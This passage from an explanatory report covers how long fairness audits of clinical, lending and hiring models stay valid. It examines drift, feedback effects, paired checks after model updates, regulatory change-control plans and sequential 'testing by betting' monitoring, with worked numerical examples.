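The pneumonia model shows why one measure is not enough. Its gap in calibration error between women and men narrowed while its gap in accuracy widened, so a hospital tracking only one of them would have reported either progress or a growing problem, depending on which it chose. Even the narrower calibration gap was hardly progress, because calibration error rose for men and stayed about the same for women.

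Updating the pneumonia model improved its calibration more for men than for women, which restored the gap. Davis and colleagues suggest this happened because men made up 91 per cent of cases and so dominated the adjustment. The readmission model's performance declined overall, but its gaps between Black and White patients remained stable. A hospital therefore can't tell from overall accuracy alone whether a model has become less fair.

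The study is also a reason to be cautious about relying on equalised odds. False-positive rates rose for both men and women in all three frozen models, and the gap between the sexes widened. If only base rates had changed, false-positive rates would have stayed the same within each group, so something else must have changed, such as the patients, their treatment or the way hospitals recorded their data. The study does not separate these causes. Over the same years, women's share of operations rose from 7.6 to 11.5 per cent, the readmission rate fell from 9.3 to 7.3 per cent, and the pandemic disrupted outcomes in 2020.

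Davis and colleagues built the models for research, and no surgeon acted on the predictions, so the results leave out any effect a live system would have had on care. The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, although they used a stricter significance threshold of 1 per cent. Their table of starting gaps has 54 entries, so at that threshold chance alone should produce, on average, less than one false trend in the frozen models. The trends are therefore probably real, but with a million and a half operations, even a trend too small to change anyone's treatment could be statistically significant.

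Some of the starting gaps were also very uncertain. In the 2013 test, the death model's true-positive rate was 8.6 points higher for women, with a 95 per cent interval from 22.5 points lower to 21.5 points higher. A single test of that size could not show whether the model was fair on that measure in 2013, let alone later.

### Systems that change their own results

A system in daily use can change the outcomes that testers later compare with its predictions. CHARTwatch, a Canadian hospital system, warns staff when a patient on a general medicine ward is likely to die or need intensive care. Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2025) compared a period before its introduction with one from late 2020 to mid-2022. They examined CHARTwatch's performance by age, sex, homelessness, and the wealth and racial make-up of patients' neighbourhoods. Most studies examine less than this. *Machine Learning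 in Palliative Care*, a review that includes this evaluation, found that only 8 of 121 studies fully reported on equity.

CHARTwatch's true-positive rates were broadly similar across the groups, but its false-positive rate was highest among the oldest patients. Deaths among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1 to 1.6 per cent, with no significant differences between groups. A test of error rates would not have detected that the share of homeless patients with a recorded decision about resuscitation rose from 2.7 to 27.5 per cent, while the share among other patients did not change significantly.

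The evaluation can't show whether a gap grew from one quarter to the next, because it compared only two periods. It also had little power to compare small groups. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a separate study of the system's effects, with 13,649 general-medicine admissions. At a death rate of about 2 per cent, that many admissions would include fewer than 300 deaths across all groups.

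Successful alerts can also distort later tests. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups would deteriorate without treatment, and a system flags 80 of them in each group. Staff prevent 40 of the flagged cases in group A but only 10 in group B. Hospital records then contain 60 deteriorations in group A, 40 of them flagged, and 90 in group B, 70 of them flagged. With apparent true-positive rates of 67 and 78 per cent, the system seems to work less well for group A, although it flagged both groups equally and group A benefited more. A hospital can reduce this problem by keeping the test result from before launch and recording what staff did after each alert.

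#### Lending and policing

Evidence from lending is thinner. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, John (2025) used loan records from 2015 to 2024, training a new model each year on all earlier years and testing it on the next. John reports that adjusting the explanations and decision thresholds as borrowers changed reduced disparities between groups without making predictions less accurate. However, John does not name the lender or dataset, and yearly retraining makes it hard to separate the effects of changes in borrowers from those of changes in the model. The study therefore gives little indication of how long a test result for a frozen credit model would hold.

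Simulations can isolate the effect of a system's own decisions. She, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *FairSense*, simulated lenders whose decisions altered applicants' credit scores. A score rose when a borrower repaid and fell when one defaulted. Suppose repayment adds 12 points and default subtracts 40. In a group where 10 per cent of borrowers default, the average change per loan is:

0.90 × 12 − 0.10 × 40 = 6.8 points

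In a group where 20 per cent default, it is 1.6 points. The two groups could start with the same average score and be more than 5 points apart after one loan per borrower. A lender that kept the same cut-off and approved the groups equally at first would gradually approve fewer people from the second group.

She and colleagues ran each combination of settings many times, because the results were partly random.

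| Simulated system | Combinations of settings | Gap between groups | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 768 | Difference in approval rates between Black and White applicants | Grew by 3.2 points |
| Opioid risk scores | 168 | Difference in average risk score between men and women | Grew from 0.25 to 2.9 per cent |
| Predictive policing | 105 | Difference between districts in predicted crime hotspots | Grew from 0.7 to 21.5 per cent |

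The policing system had the strongest feedback. Officers discovered more crime where the model sent them, and the model then predicted more crime there. The gap grew less when officers also discovered more of the crime elsewhere.

In the lending simulation, growth in the approval-rate gap depended far more on the lender's policy than on how quickly credit scores changed. The gap grew less when the lender maximised profit than when it equalised true-positive rates. The profit-maximising lender was not necessarily fairer overall, because the researchers measured growth from the starting gap, and a gap that starts large may have less room to grow.

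These figures depend on rules the researchers chose for how people respond, so they are not forecasts. The researchers present the tool as a way to find out which design choices matter. A simulated step has no fixed length in months, so the results can't be used to set an expiry date for a test. They do suggest that a test before launch will go out of date sooner if the system's decisions affect its future data. Police forces and lenders have more reason to worry about this than an employer that assesses most applicants only once.

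### When one test may be enough

Some systems need very little retesting. Rotalinti and colleagues expect models that have large, stable historical datasets or serve fairly static populations to need few updates. They add that gradual drift, such as a change in a region's age structure, may take 5 to 10 years. In the VA study, the gaps in calibration error between Black and White patients were mostly stable for nine years. If a company uses a frozen tool for a single six-week hiring round, a good test on the first weeks' applicants may reasonably cover the rest.

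Frequent tests on small samples can also mislead. If each test covers 100 men and 100 women and the true impact ratio stays at 0.90, about a fifth of results will fall below 0.80 by chance. An employer that tests every quarter will therefore get at least one false alarm in about 60 per cent of years. One test on a full year's applicants would be more informative than four quarterly tests judged separately.

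It is hard to show that a system is stable. An employer can't infer stability from a lack of complaints, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to fairness gaps, as the VA readmission model shows. But the employer can check for stability without repeating the whole test, by confirming the model's version and cut-off, comparing this year's applicants with last year's, and following up a sample of them. The old result is still good evidence if little has changed. Without these checks, it is evidence only about the period it covers.

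### Guarantees for a stated range of change

A tester can also calculate in advance how much change a result could survive. For a change in base rates, the selection-rate formula is enough. With the error rates in the earlier example, the impact ratio stays at 0.80 or above if:

B's base rate ≥ 0.80 × A's base rate − 0.067

| Group A's base rate | Lowest base rate for group B that keeps the ratio at 0.80 |
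|---|---|
| 40% | 25% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 60% | 41% |

The employer could then state that its result holds whenever group A's base rate is at most 50 per cent and group B's is at least 34 per cent, provided the error rates have not changed. If the sample was small, the employer should use the less favourable ends of the error rates' intervals.

The Wasserstein audit calculates the largest gap that could arise if people's data shifted slightly. Ehyaei and colleagues define a radius, which is the largest average shift that the guarantee should cover. They prove that with enough data, the worst gap within the radius is very likely to be at least as large as the true gap in the wider population. The tester has to widen the radius to allow for sampling error, by an amount that halves when the sample is four times as large. The researchers checked this on home-equity loan applications by drawing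 10,000 samples of 1,000 records and training a new model on each. The calculated worst case usually exceeded the gap in the full dataset, as it should.

The guarantee does not cover changes in base rates. Ehyaei and colleagues hold group membership and outcomes fixed and let only the other data about each person change, so the shares of good and unsuitable candidates in each group stay the same. The guarantee would therefore not cover the fall in group B's base rate from 50 to 30 per cent in the earlier example, however large a radius the tester chose. A company that advertised its tool as "certified fair under distribution shift" on this basis could fail the four-fifths rule even though the certificate was correct.

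The method also assumes that the model gives the same answer to the same input every time, which many language models do not. The model's scores must also change smoothly as the data change. Many neural networks meet this condition, but the VA study's random forests do not, because their scores move in steps. The guarantee also doesn't cover a new definition of the outcome.

The largest practical problem is choosing the radius. A small radius may not cover next year's applicants, and a large one may give a worst case so bad that no useful system would pass. The best available guide is how far applicants' data moved between earlier years. A tester can measure this and set the radius somewhat above the largest movement. The two calculations are best used together, with a stated range for base rates and a radius for the other data. They do not combine into one guarantee, because each assumes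 that the changes covered by the other have not happened.

### Setting an expiry date

None of this evidence supports a standard lifetime of six months or a year for every system. A tester can instead base the date on how far the result is from the tolerance and how quickly earlier results have changed:

months until expiry = 12 × (distance from the tolerance to the nearest end of the interval / largest change seen in a year)

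Suppose the tolerance is an impact ratio of 0.80, and the ratio has never changed by more than 0.06 in a year. A result with an interval of 0.83 to 0.91 would expire after six months, because its lower end is 0.03 above the tolerance and 12 × 0.03 / 0.06 = 6. A result with an interval of 0.93 to 0.99 would last 26 months by the same calculation, but an employer in New York would still need a new audit after 12. The sample record's interval, 0.74 to 0.96, includes the tolerance, so the result was inconclusive from the start and has no period of validity as evidence of fairness.

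The period should begin when the data end, not when the auditor signs the report. Under a 12-month limit counted this way, HackerRank's 2024 report would have expired before its auditor signed it.

An organisation with no earlier results can often create some. If it has kept old applications, it can run the current model on those from each of the past few years, excluding any that the vendor used for training, and calculate how much the ratio would have moved. Davis and colleagues did much the same with old surgical records. This method misses changes that the system itself causes, so a lender or police force should choose a shorter period than the calculation gives. An organisation with no usable history should start with a short period, such as three months, and extend it if the results are steady.

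The formula covers only gradual drift. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that abrupt drift can appear within days or weeks, for example after a new clinical guideline or diagnostic device. The record should therefore also list events that end its validity early.

| Event | Results that no longer hold |
|---|---|
| The vendor retrains or replaces the model | All of them, until a test compares the two versions |
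| The employer changes the cut-off | Selection rates, error rates and precision |
| The organisation uses the system for a new job, region or group of patients | All of them, for the new use |
| A new form, scanner or coding system changes the input data | All of them |
| The definition of the outcome changes | Error rates, precision and calibration, but not selection rates |
| Applicants or base rates change by more than a limit set in advance | Selection rates and precision, and error rates too if the new people differ from earlier ones with the same outcome |
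| Staff start to act on the output differently | Any measure that relies on outcomes recorded after the change |

The sample record lists only changes to the model and the cut-off. Adding a numerical limit on changes in applicants would make it stronger. The limit could be a change of more than 5 points in any group's selection rate over a quarter, if the groups are large enough that a change of that size is unlikely to happen by chance. Regular monitoring can show when a system crosses the limit.

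Rotalinti and colleagues recommend two limits, one that triggers a warning and a higher one that requires action. Both should depend on how much harm an error could do. They would accept a larger increase in false positives from a screening system, where these mainly create extra work, than in missed cases from a system that decides which patients need urgent care. A hospital could keep using the screening system while it ran a new test, but might have to suspend the urgent-care system until it had a result.

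## Retesting after the model is updated

Vendors usually update a model because its overall accuracy has slipped. Updating it on recent data can restore that accuracy, but any fairness gap may stay the same, narrow or widen.

Suppose 90 per cent of a hospital's patients are men, and its risk model no longer predicts the right average risk. The simplest repair shifts every patient's predicted risk by the same amount, so that the average prediction matches the average outcome. In the table, a positive error means the model predicts too high a risk.

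| Error before (men, women) | Correction | Error after (men, women) | Gap in size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3, +3 points | −3.0 | 0, 0 | 0 before, 0 after |
| +2, +6 points | −2.4 | −0.4, +3.6 | 4.0 before, 3.2 after |
| +3, −1 points | −2.6 | +0.4, −3.6 | 2.0 before, 3.2 after |

The average error is zero after each update, but in the last case the model now understates women's risk by 3.6 points, so some women may miss treatment. The correction depends mostly on men because they are most of the patients. This is probably also why updating the Veterans Affairs pneumonia model improved its calibration more for men than for women.

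Full retraining can change the gap in accuracy between groups without changing overall accuracy, and this change cannot be predicted from test results for the old version. Suppose an update corrects 30 of a model's errors among 500 men and 500 women, and makes 30 new ones. If 25 of the corrections are for men and 25 of the new errors are for women, accuracy rises by 4 points for men and falls by 4 points for women.

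### Running both versions on the same cases

Comparing the old published result with a new one doesn't isolate the effect of the update, because the people have changed as well as the model. Suppose the gap in true-positive rates was 6 points in March and 9 points in October, after an update in June. If the old version would have had a gap of 11 points on October's patients, the update reduced the gap, even though it was wider in October than in March.

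A paired comparison separates the two effects by running the frozen and updated models on the same cases. Ceross and Zhu describe this method for a programme of updates over several periods.

1. Keep a working copy of the frozen model. Choose the reporting periods, and the smallest change that matters, before seeing any results.
2. In each period, collect fresh cases with known outcomes. Neither version may have trained on them, and nobody may have used them to decide on an update.
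3. Run both versions on every case.
4. Calculate each version's true-positive rate for each group, and the absolute gap between the groups, which ignores which group is ahead. Repeat this separately for false-positive rates.
5. Subtract the frozen model's gap from the updated model's gap in each period, then average the differences, giving every period equal weight.

change in gap = average over periods of (|updated model's gap| − |frozen model's gap|)

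A negative result means that updating reduced the gap. Here is an invented example for a model that flags ill patients.

| Period | Version | True-positive rate, men | True-positive rate, women | Absolute gap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Frozen | 80% | 70% | 10 points | |
| | Updated | 84% | 78% | 6 points | −4 points |
| April to June | Frozen | 78% | 66% | 12 points | |
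| | Updated | 80% | 70% | 10 points | −2 points |

The gap narrowed by 3 points on average, and the updated model flagged a larger share of both ill men and ill women. Suppose it had instead flagged 73 per cent of ill men and 70 per cent of ill women from January to March. The gap would have been 3 points, 7 points smaller than under the frozen model. That looks like a better result, but the updated model would have flagged no more ill women than the frozen model did, and it would have missed seven more of every 100 ill men. The tester therefore has to report each group's rates alongside the change in the gap.

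Ceross and Zhu found something similar when they applied the comparison to US census records on employment from 29 states. Compared with the frozen model, regular updates reduced the average gap in false-positive rates between Black and White people by 0.69 points but raised the false-positive rate for Black people by 0.56 points. When the researchers weighted each record by the number of people it represented, the same predictions showed the gap widening by 0.53 points, so a tester also needs to choose the weights in advance.

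The average over periods can also hide a recent problem. If the update reduced the gap by 6 points in the first period and increased it by 4 in the second, the average change is −1 point, even though the version now in use is less fair than the frozen version.

### How often the comparison gives a wrong verdict

In a simulation, researchers know the true change, so they can count the wrong verdicts. Ceross and Zhu used 20 simulated histories of a model with regular updates and drift in subgroups. They audited true-positive rates 100 times in each history, with 1,250 fresh cases in each of ten periods, for 2,000 audits in total. The verdict was a reduction or an increase only if the whole 95 per cent interval lay more than 0.5 points from zero in that direction. It was "within the margin" if the whole interval lay within 0.5 points of zero, and inconclusive otherwise.

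The researchers then changed only how they built the interval. Both main methods resample the data many times and recalculate the result each time. The percentile method takes the middle 95 per cent of the recalculated results as its range. The basic method reflects that range around the original estimate. If the estimate is −1.5 points and the percentile interval runs from −2.4 to 0.3, the basic interval runs from −3.3 to −0.6. Both are 2.7 points wide, but the percentile interval includes zero, so the result is inconclusive, whereas under the basic method it counts as a reduction. A third method also reflects the range but draws smaller samples.

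| Method | Intervals containing the true change | Correct conclusive verdicts | Incorrect verdicts | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 92.20% | 78 | 3 | 1,919 |
| Basic | 84.55% | 376 | 43 | 1,581 |
| Basic, smaller redrawn samples | 78.55% | 508 | 64 | 1,428 |

Thirteen of the basic method's 43 errors were findings of a reduction that had not happened. Among the audits that reached a verdict, 3.7 per cent were wrong with the percentile method and 10.3 per cent with the basic method. A vendor that prefers clear answers could choose the basic method for that reason alone, and a reader could not tell from the width of the intervals, which is the same for both methods.

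The percentile method is not always safer, though. It did much worse in another simulation, where the frozen model had a true-positive rate of 50 per cent in both groups and the updated model had rates of 50 and 55 per cent, so the true gap grew by 5 points. Each period had 500 relevant cases in the smaller group and 2,000 in the larger one. Chance inflates small gaps the most, so it added an average of 1.99 points to the frozen model's measured gap but only 0.04 points to the updated model's.

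expected result = (5 + 0.04) − (0 + 1.99) = 3.05 points

Averaging over ten periods cuts the random scatter to about a third, but the results still centre on the wrong number. In 2,000 audits of this case, the percentile interval contained the true value of 5 points 12 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for the basic interval. Even so, 58 per cent of the percentile audits correctly declared an increase, and none gave a wrong verdict. The comparison was reliable about the direction of the change here but understated its size.

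More cases in each period would reduce this error, so a tester with small groups may do better with two half-years than with four quarters. If 10 per cent of women have the condition, a hospital needs about 5,000 women in each period to get 500 cases for estimating the true-positive rate. These simulations used one simple type of model, so error rates for other systems may differ. The results are still a good reason to ask how a vendor calculated its interval before accepting a claim that an update made a model fairer.

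### Four ways to update a diabetes model

The vendor's choice of training data also affects the result. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, used four US datasets on 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes, most of them children. Their models predicted whether a person would have more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar in a week, each lasting at least three hours. The researchers divided each dataset into six chronological batches and compared four strategies: retraining on all past data, on a random subset of it, on the latest batch alone, or not at all.

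The table gives the average gap in true-positive rates between two groups for each characteristic. The last column shows how well the model ranked high-risk weeks above low-risk ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Strategy | Sex | Age | Carer's education | Family income | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 21 points | 16 | 25 | 19 | 0.59 to 0.62 |
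| Latest batch only | 13 points | 17 | 20 | 19 | 0.60 to 0.61 |
| Random subset of past data | 17 points | 13 | 15 | 17 | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| All past data | 16 points | 12 | 17 | 17 | 0.64 to 0.65 |

Bilionis and colleagues conclude that retraining on the latest batch consistently made disparities worse, but their figures only partly support this. For age, education and income, that strategy produced larger disparities than the two that used older data, but it had the smallest gap between the sexes. The batches were also small, averaging about 17 to 30 people each, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

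The evidence on changed predictions is more useful, because accuracy figures would not show these changes. Up to 7 per cent of predictions flipped between high and low risk from one version to the next. Frequent flips affected 5.4 per cent of people in lower-income families and 3.6 per cent in higher-income ones, and were also more common among girls and older children. Retraining on all past data gave the most stable predictions. It scored 0.07 or 0.08 on the researchers' measure of arbitrariness, which is based on how often retrained models disagree about the same case, while retraining on the latest batch scored 0.11.

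The researchers also tried letting the system withhold predictions for patients unlike those in its training data. This generally improved accuracy on the remaining cases, but 8.4 per cent of people in lower-income families lost more than a tenth of their weekly predictions, compared with 5.3 per cent in higher-income families. A test that counted only the predictions the system made would not show that difference.

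### Which updates keep the gap the same

An auditor might prefer to approve a range of future updates at once. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) worked out when this is possible for the gap in selection rates. The model's owner gives the auditor a sample of people with the current model's decisions, and a list of models it might switch to. The auditor looks for models on the list whose gap is within a chosen tolerance of the current model's. Any of these is an acceptable update, even if it makes different decisions about individuals. An earlier approach required the new model to give the same answers on the auditor's test cases, which left the owner almost no room to change the model.

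For a list of N models, the number of cases that is enough to find a matching one is of this order:

cases = (18 / tolerance²) × ln(8N / permitted chance of failure)

With 100 models, a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives about 70,000 cases. A list of 10,000 models would need about 103,000, but tightening the tolerance to 1 point would raise the figure for 100 models to 1.7 million. Measuring one known model's gap to within 5 points takes only about 770 people from each group. The formula's figures are high partly because they have to be enough for any population and every model on the list. In experiments with 1,000 cases, the estimated gap was wrong by 2.3 points on criminal-justice data and 0.8 points on student records.

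Some lists are endless, such as a list of every possible setting of a certain type of model. The number of cases needed then depends on how many different patterns of group treatment the models can produce. For example, there are eight ways to select from three people, two in group A and one in group B, but only five different gaps, because it doesn't matter which person in group A is selected, and selecting everyone gives the same zero gap as selecting no one. Ajarra and Basu use this to show that auditing the gap can require less information than learning the model. They also prove that no finite sample is enough if the models on the list are flexible enough to fit any pattern of decisions.

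The theory assumes that the cases are independent draws from the population the new model will be used on, so it does not cover drift. It also relies on the owner to declare every model it might use. Keeping the same gap in selection rates is also a weak guarantee. If the old model selected 50 and 45 per cent of two groups and the new one selects 30 and 25 per cent, the gap is still 5 points, but the impact ratio has fallen from 0.90 to 0.83. The new model's true-positive rates could differ by any amount. For now, an employer with a handful of candidate models would do better to test each one directly.

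### A full retest, a paired check or a log entry

CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, published *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* in 2026. The paper describes several changes to a hiring tool that are hard to classify legally, including routine retraining on recent applications, a lower cut-off and a new underlying model. Deciding which test each change needs is easier, because the choice depends on what the change could affect.

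| Change | Minimum response |
|---|---|
| New page layout or security patch, with the same model file, settings and arithmetic | Log entry with the matching hashes |
| Retraining on newer data of the same kind | Paired check |
| New cut-off or scoring weights | Paired check on stored applications |
| Replacement of the language model behind the tool | Paired check before the supplier withdraws the old model |
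| Update to another system that supplies one of the inputs | Paired check with the old and new inputs |
| New kind of input, such as video interviews | Full retest |
| Use for a new job, region or group of patients | Full retest |
| New definition of the outcome | Full retest |

A log entry is enough without a retest only if the organisation's records establish that the two versions are the same. Identical answers on a sample do not prove this, since the versions could still give different answers for people outside the sample.

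Changes to inputs from other systems are easy to overlook. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one system's risk score sets the alarm thresholds of another system on the ward. An update that makes the score more accurate for elderly patients could make the ward alarms worse, even though nobody has changed the ward system.

A paired check of selection rates, which runs the old and new versions on the same applicants, is easy because it needs no data on outcomes. Suppose an employer runs both versions on 1,000 past applicants from each of two groups. Each version selects about half of each group, and the versions disagree on 5 per cent of decisions. If both versions favour the same group, the margin of error on the change in the gap between the groups' selection rates is about 2 percentage points. It would be about 6 points if each version were tested on a separate sample. To check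 error rates, the employer has to use older cases with known outcomes and repeat the check when newer outcomes arrive.

Testers should compare each updated model with both the version it replaces and the last version that had a full test. Otherwise, ten updates that each widen the gap by 0.4 points could all pass a limit of 0.5 points and together widen it by 4 points.

The team that trains the model should not hold the test data. If it can try 20 versions of the model on the same cases and submit the one with the smallest gap between groups, it will tend to pick one that did well by luck. An outside auditor, or a department that does not report to the developers, should keep the cases and return only the verdict. In hiring, the employer or its auditor is better placed than the vendor to do this because the employer can survey applicants about their race and sex.

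Once a result has decided whether an update goes ahead, the cases behind it have influenced the model's history, so Ceross and Zhu's later audit may not reuse them. The holder should therefore divide each period's cases at random, using one part to approve updates and withholding the other until the audit.

### Pre-agreed change plans

Medical regulators have done the most to set such rules before an update exists. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make to a device. It submits the plan when it applies to sell the device or submits a later change. If the regulator authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how this works for AI devices in the United States.

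The IMDRF, an international group of regulators, has since agreed on common principles. Under its *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), a plan should list the changes, give a method for testing and releasing each one, and assess their separate and combined effects. The acceptance criteria should be "quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk, and clinically meaningful", and the manufacturer must have a way to stop the release of a change that fails them. Every change must stay within the device's original purpose. A change to the plan itself will usually need a new authorisation.

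These principles fit a bias test well, but they let the manufacturer propose the performance measures. A plan could set limits only on overall accuracy, and an update like the one in the last row of the hospital example would then pass. IMDRF also allows for plans that adapt a device to individual hospitals, which would require a separate paired check at each one. Its document is not binding, and some countries do not accept such plans.

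The EU's AI Act, whose rules extend to hiring and credit, requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. This assessment is the check that a provider must complete before sale. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count. An employer that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties.

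CERRE notes that it is unclear whether routine retraining affects compliance when it shifts a hiring tool's performance between demographic groups. It suggests that official guidance should treat a significant change in bias as a sign that compliance is affected. That would give providers a reason to state a limit on the fairness gap in the first assessment. Without a stated limit, providers have an incentive to describe future changes as broadly as possible.

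The UK's position is less settled. Its medicines regulator, the MHRA, published five guiding principles with the FDA and Health Canada in *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2023), and held a workshop on the plans in February 2026. The government had not yet responded when the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026) in September.

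New York's hiring law has no equivalent, but an employer could write a change plan into its contract with the vendor. The plan might allow retraining every three months on the latest year of applications for the same jobs. The vendor could release a new version only if the whole interval for the paired change in the selection-rate gap were below 3 points and the new version's impact ratio were at least 0.80.

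The plan also has to state what happens when the test result is inconclusive. Blocking every update with an inconclusive result would be a mistake, since the percentile method left 96 per cent of the simulated audits inconclusive and the old model may be getting worse. In the diabetes study, the models that nobody retrained had the largest gaps by sex and by carer's education. A reasonable rule would let the update go ahead if the data rule out a large increase in the gap, and require a second check once more cases are available.

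## Monitoring between tests

A change plan covers the vendor's updates to the model, but it doesn't help when only the applicant pool changes. To notice a change in the pool before the next scheduled test, the employer has to look at results as they arrive.

### Three schedules

An employer can test at fixed intervals, test after particular events, or monitor every decision.

| Schedule | How soon it can detect a change | Data needed | Main cost |
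|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed intervals | At the next test, on average six months after the change for a yearly test and six weeks for a quarterly one | Enough people from each group in every period | An audit fee or staff time for each test |
| After events | Within days, if the employer knows about the event | Stored applications on which to run the old and new versions | A log of events, and one test for each |
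| Continuous | After enough people have applied to reveal the gap | The group and decision for each person, soon after the decision | Setting up the monitor and investigating alarms |

More frequent tests are not always better at finding problems. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply each month, and software that used to select 50 per cent of each group starts selecting only 40 per cent of the women. The table gives the chance that an ordinary significance test at the 5 per cent level detects this gap, if the gap lasts for the whole period tested.

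| Test | People per group | Chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 100 | 29% |
| Quarterly | 300 | 69% |
| Yearly | 1,200 | Over 99% |

The yearly test is much less likely to detect a gap that is recent. If the software began to favour men only in the last three months, the gap over the whole year would be 2.5 points, and the test would detect it less than a quarter of the time.

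With event-triggered testing, the employer can run a paired check on the day the vendor retrains the model instead of waiting for the next scheduled test. This is probably the cheapest protection against changes the employer knows about, but a gradual change in who applies would not trigger a test.

### Why an ordinary test can't simply be repeated

False alarms accumulate over repeated tests, as they do over comparisons between many groups. If an employer tests fair software at the 5 per cent level every month, on new applicants each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

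1 − 0.95^12 = 0.46

With weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 93 per cent. If the employer instead adds each month's applicants to the earlier ones and tests the growing total, the chance is lower because the results overlap, but it is still about one in five. The risk grows for as long as the employer keeps testing, and with enough tests a false alarm is practically certain.

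The employer could make each test stricter by dividing the 5 per cent equally among the 12 tests. A monthly result would then count as significant only if its p-value was 0.0042 or less, and the risk of a false alarm during the year would be at most 5 per cent. But a monthly test would detect the 10-point gap only about 7 per cent of the time, and the employer would have to decide in advance how many tests to run.

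### Testing by betting

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) adapts a method that lets a tester look at the result after every applicant. An imaginary gambler who suspects that the software is unfair bets on its decisions, starting with a notional stake of 1. In each round, the tester takes the next man and the next woman to apply, and scores each as 1 if the software selected them and 0 if not. Before seeing the scores, the gambler chooses a bet, λ, which is positive if men seem to be selected more often and negative if women do.

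new stake = old stake × [1 + λ × (man's score − woman's score)]

The alarm sounds when the stake reaches 1 divided by the permitted error rate, or 20 for an error rate of 5 per cent. In this invented example, λ stays at 0.4.

| Round | Man selected | Woman selected | Multiplier | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | 1.4 | 1.40 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | 1.40 |
| 3 | Yes | No | 1.4 | 1.96 |
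| 4 | No | Yes | 0.6 | 1.18 |
| 5 | Yes | No | 1.4 | 1.65 |

Nine rounds in a row in which the software selected only the man would be enough to raise the alarm, since 1.4^9 is just over 20.

In the published method, λ starts at zero, so the first round never changes the stake. After each round, a standard formula adjusts λ between −0.5 and 0.5, based on which group has been ahead and how consistently, so the tester doesn't need to guess in advance which group the software favours.

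#### Why the tester can stop at any time

If the software is fair, the stake is as likely to rise as to fall in each round, and on average it stays the same. With selection rates of 50 per cent and λ at 0.4, the average multiplier is:

(0.25 × 1.4) + (0.25 × 0.6) + (0.50 × 1) = 1

Choosing when to stop can't turn a fair game into a profitable one. Suppose many employers monitor fair software, and each stops when its stake reaches 20 or after 10,000 rounds, whichever comes first. Their average final stake is still 1. If a share q of them reached 20, those employers alone add at least 20 × q to the average, and no stake can be negative, so:

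20 × q ≤ 1, and therefore q ≤ 0.05

The same argument works for any number of rounds, so the risk of a false alarm stays at or below 5 per cent however long the monitoring lasts and however often the employer looks. Mathematicians call the general result Ville's inequality. It depends on the employer choosing each bet before seeing that round's scores and not changing it afterwards.

#### How quickly it works

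The number of rounds depends mainly on the size of the gap. Chugg and colleagues prove that the average is at most of this order:

rounds = (1 / gap²) × log[1 / (gap² × permitted error rate)]

For a more concrete figure, suppose the gambler knew the best value of λ from the start.

| Men selected | Women selected | Gap | Average rounds before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20 points | About 75 |
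| 50% | 40% | 10 points | About 300 |
| 50% | 45% | 5 points | About 1,200 |

The real method takes longer because it has to learn λ from the data. With 100 men and 100 women a month, it would take at least three months on average to detect the 10-point gap.

An employer that accepts small gaps can set a tolerance. The tester then plays two games at once, one betting that men are ahead by more than the tolerance and the other that women are:

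first game: new stake = old stake × [1 + λ × (man's score − woman's score − tolerance)]

second game: new stake = old stake × [1 + λ × (woman's score − man's score − tolerance)]

Each stake starts at 1, and the alarm sounds when either reaches 40. Here λ must never be negative, because a negative value would let a stake grow when the gap was comfortably within the tolerance. The range printed in the paper includes negative values. Allowing a tolerance slows detection, because only the part of the gap above the tolerance counts as evidence. With a tolerance of 5 points, detecting the 10-point gap takes about 1,450 rounds even with the best bets.

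The method also works when the applicants or the model change during monitoring, but an alarm is then evidence only that the groups' selection rates differed at some point, not that they differ now. The method may miss a gap that appears for a few weeks and then closes. Early results in the opposite direction can also delay an alarm, because a stake that has fallen to 0.1 has to grow 200-fold to reach 20. Restarting the stake every year limits this delay but adds a new 5 per cent risk of a false alarm each year.

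Some organisations have records that do not represent everyone the system affects, for example because they collected more data in one region. Chugg and colleagues correct for this by weighting each score. If a region has 20 per cent of the population but supplies 40 per cent of the records, its scores get a weight of 0.5. The tester must know those proportions, or at least how far off any estimates of them could be, and the weighting delays the alarm.

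#### The experiments

Chugg and colleagues tried the method on credit-default, US census and health-insurance data, using models with unequal true-positive rates. The gaps were about 3 percentage points for credit and 6 for insurance. The paper gives the census gap as about 1.1, presumably a misprint, since a difference between two rates can't exceed 1.

In a comparison with betting, an ordinary test repeated on successive batches was occasionally faster without any correction, but only with a false-alarm rate above 50 per cent. With a correction, it was usually slower. Betting kept its false-alarm rate within the chosen limit throughout.

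In another experiment, the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds. The betting method again compared well with the corrected test, whose false-alarm rate sometimes exceeded 10 per cent, the highest limit they had set.

These are good results, although the corrected test was a weak baseline. It halved the permitted error rate with each batch, so a 5 per cent limit had fallen to 0.005 per cent by the tenth batch. A correction that divided the risk equally over a known number of tests would have done better in later batches. Betting has the clearest advantage when nobody knows how long the monitoring will last.

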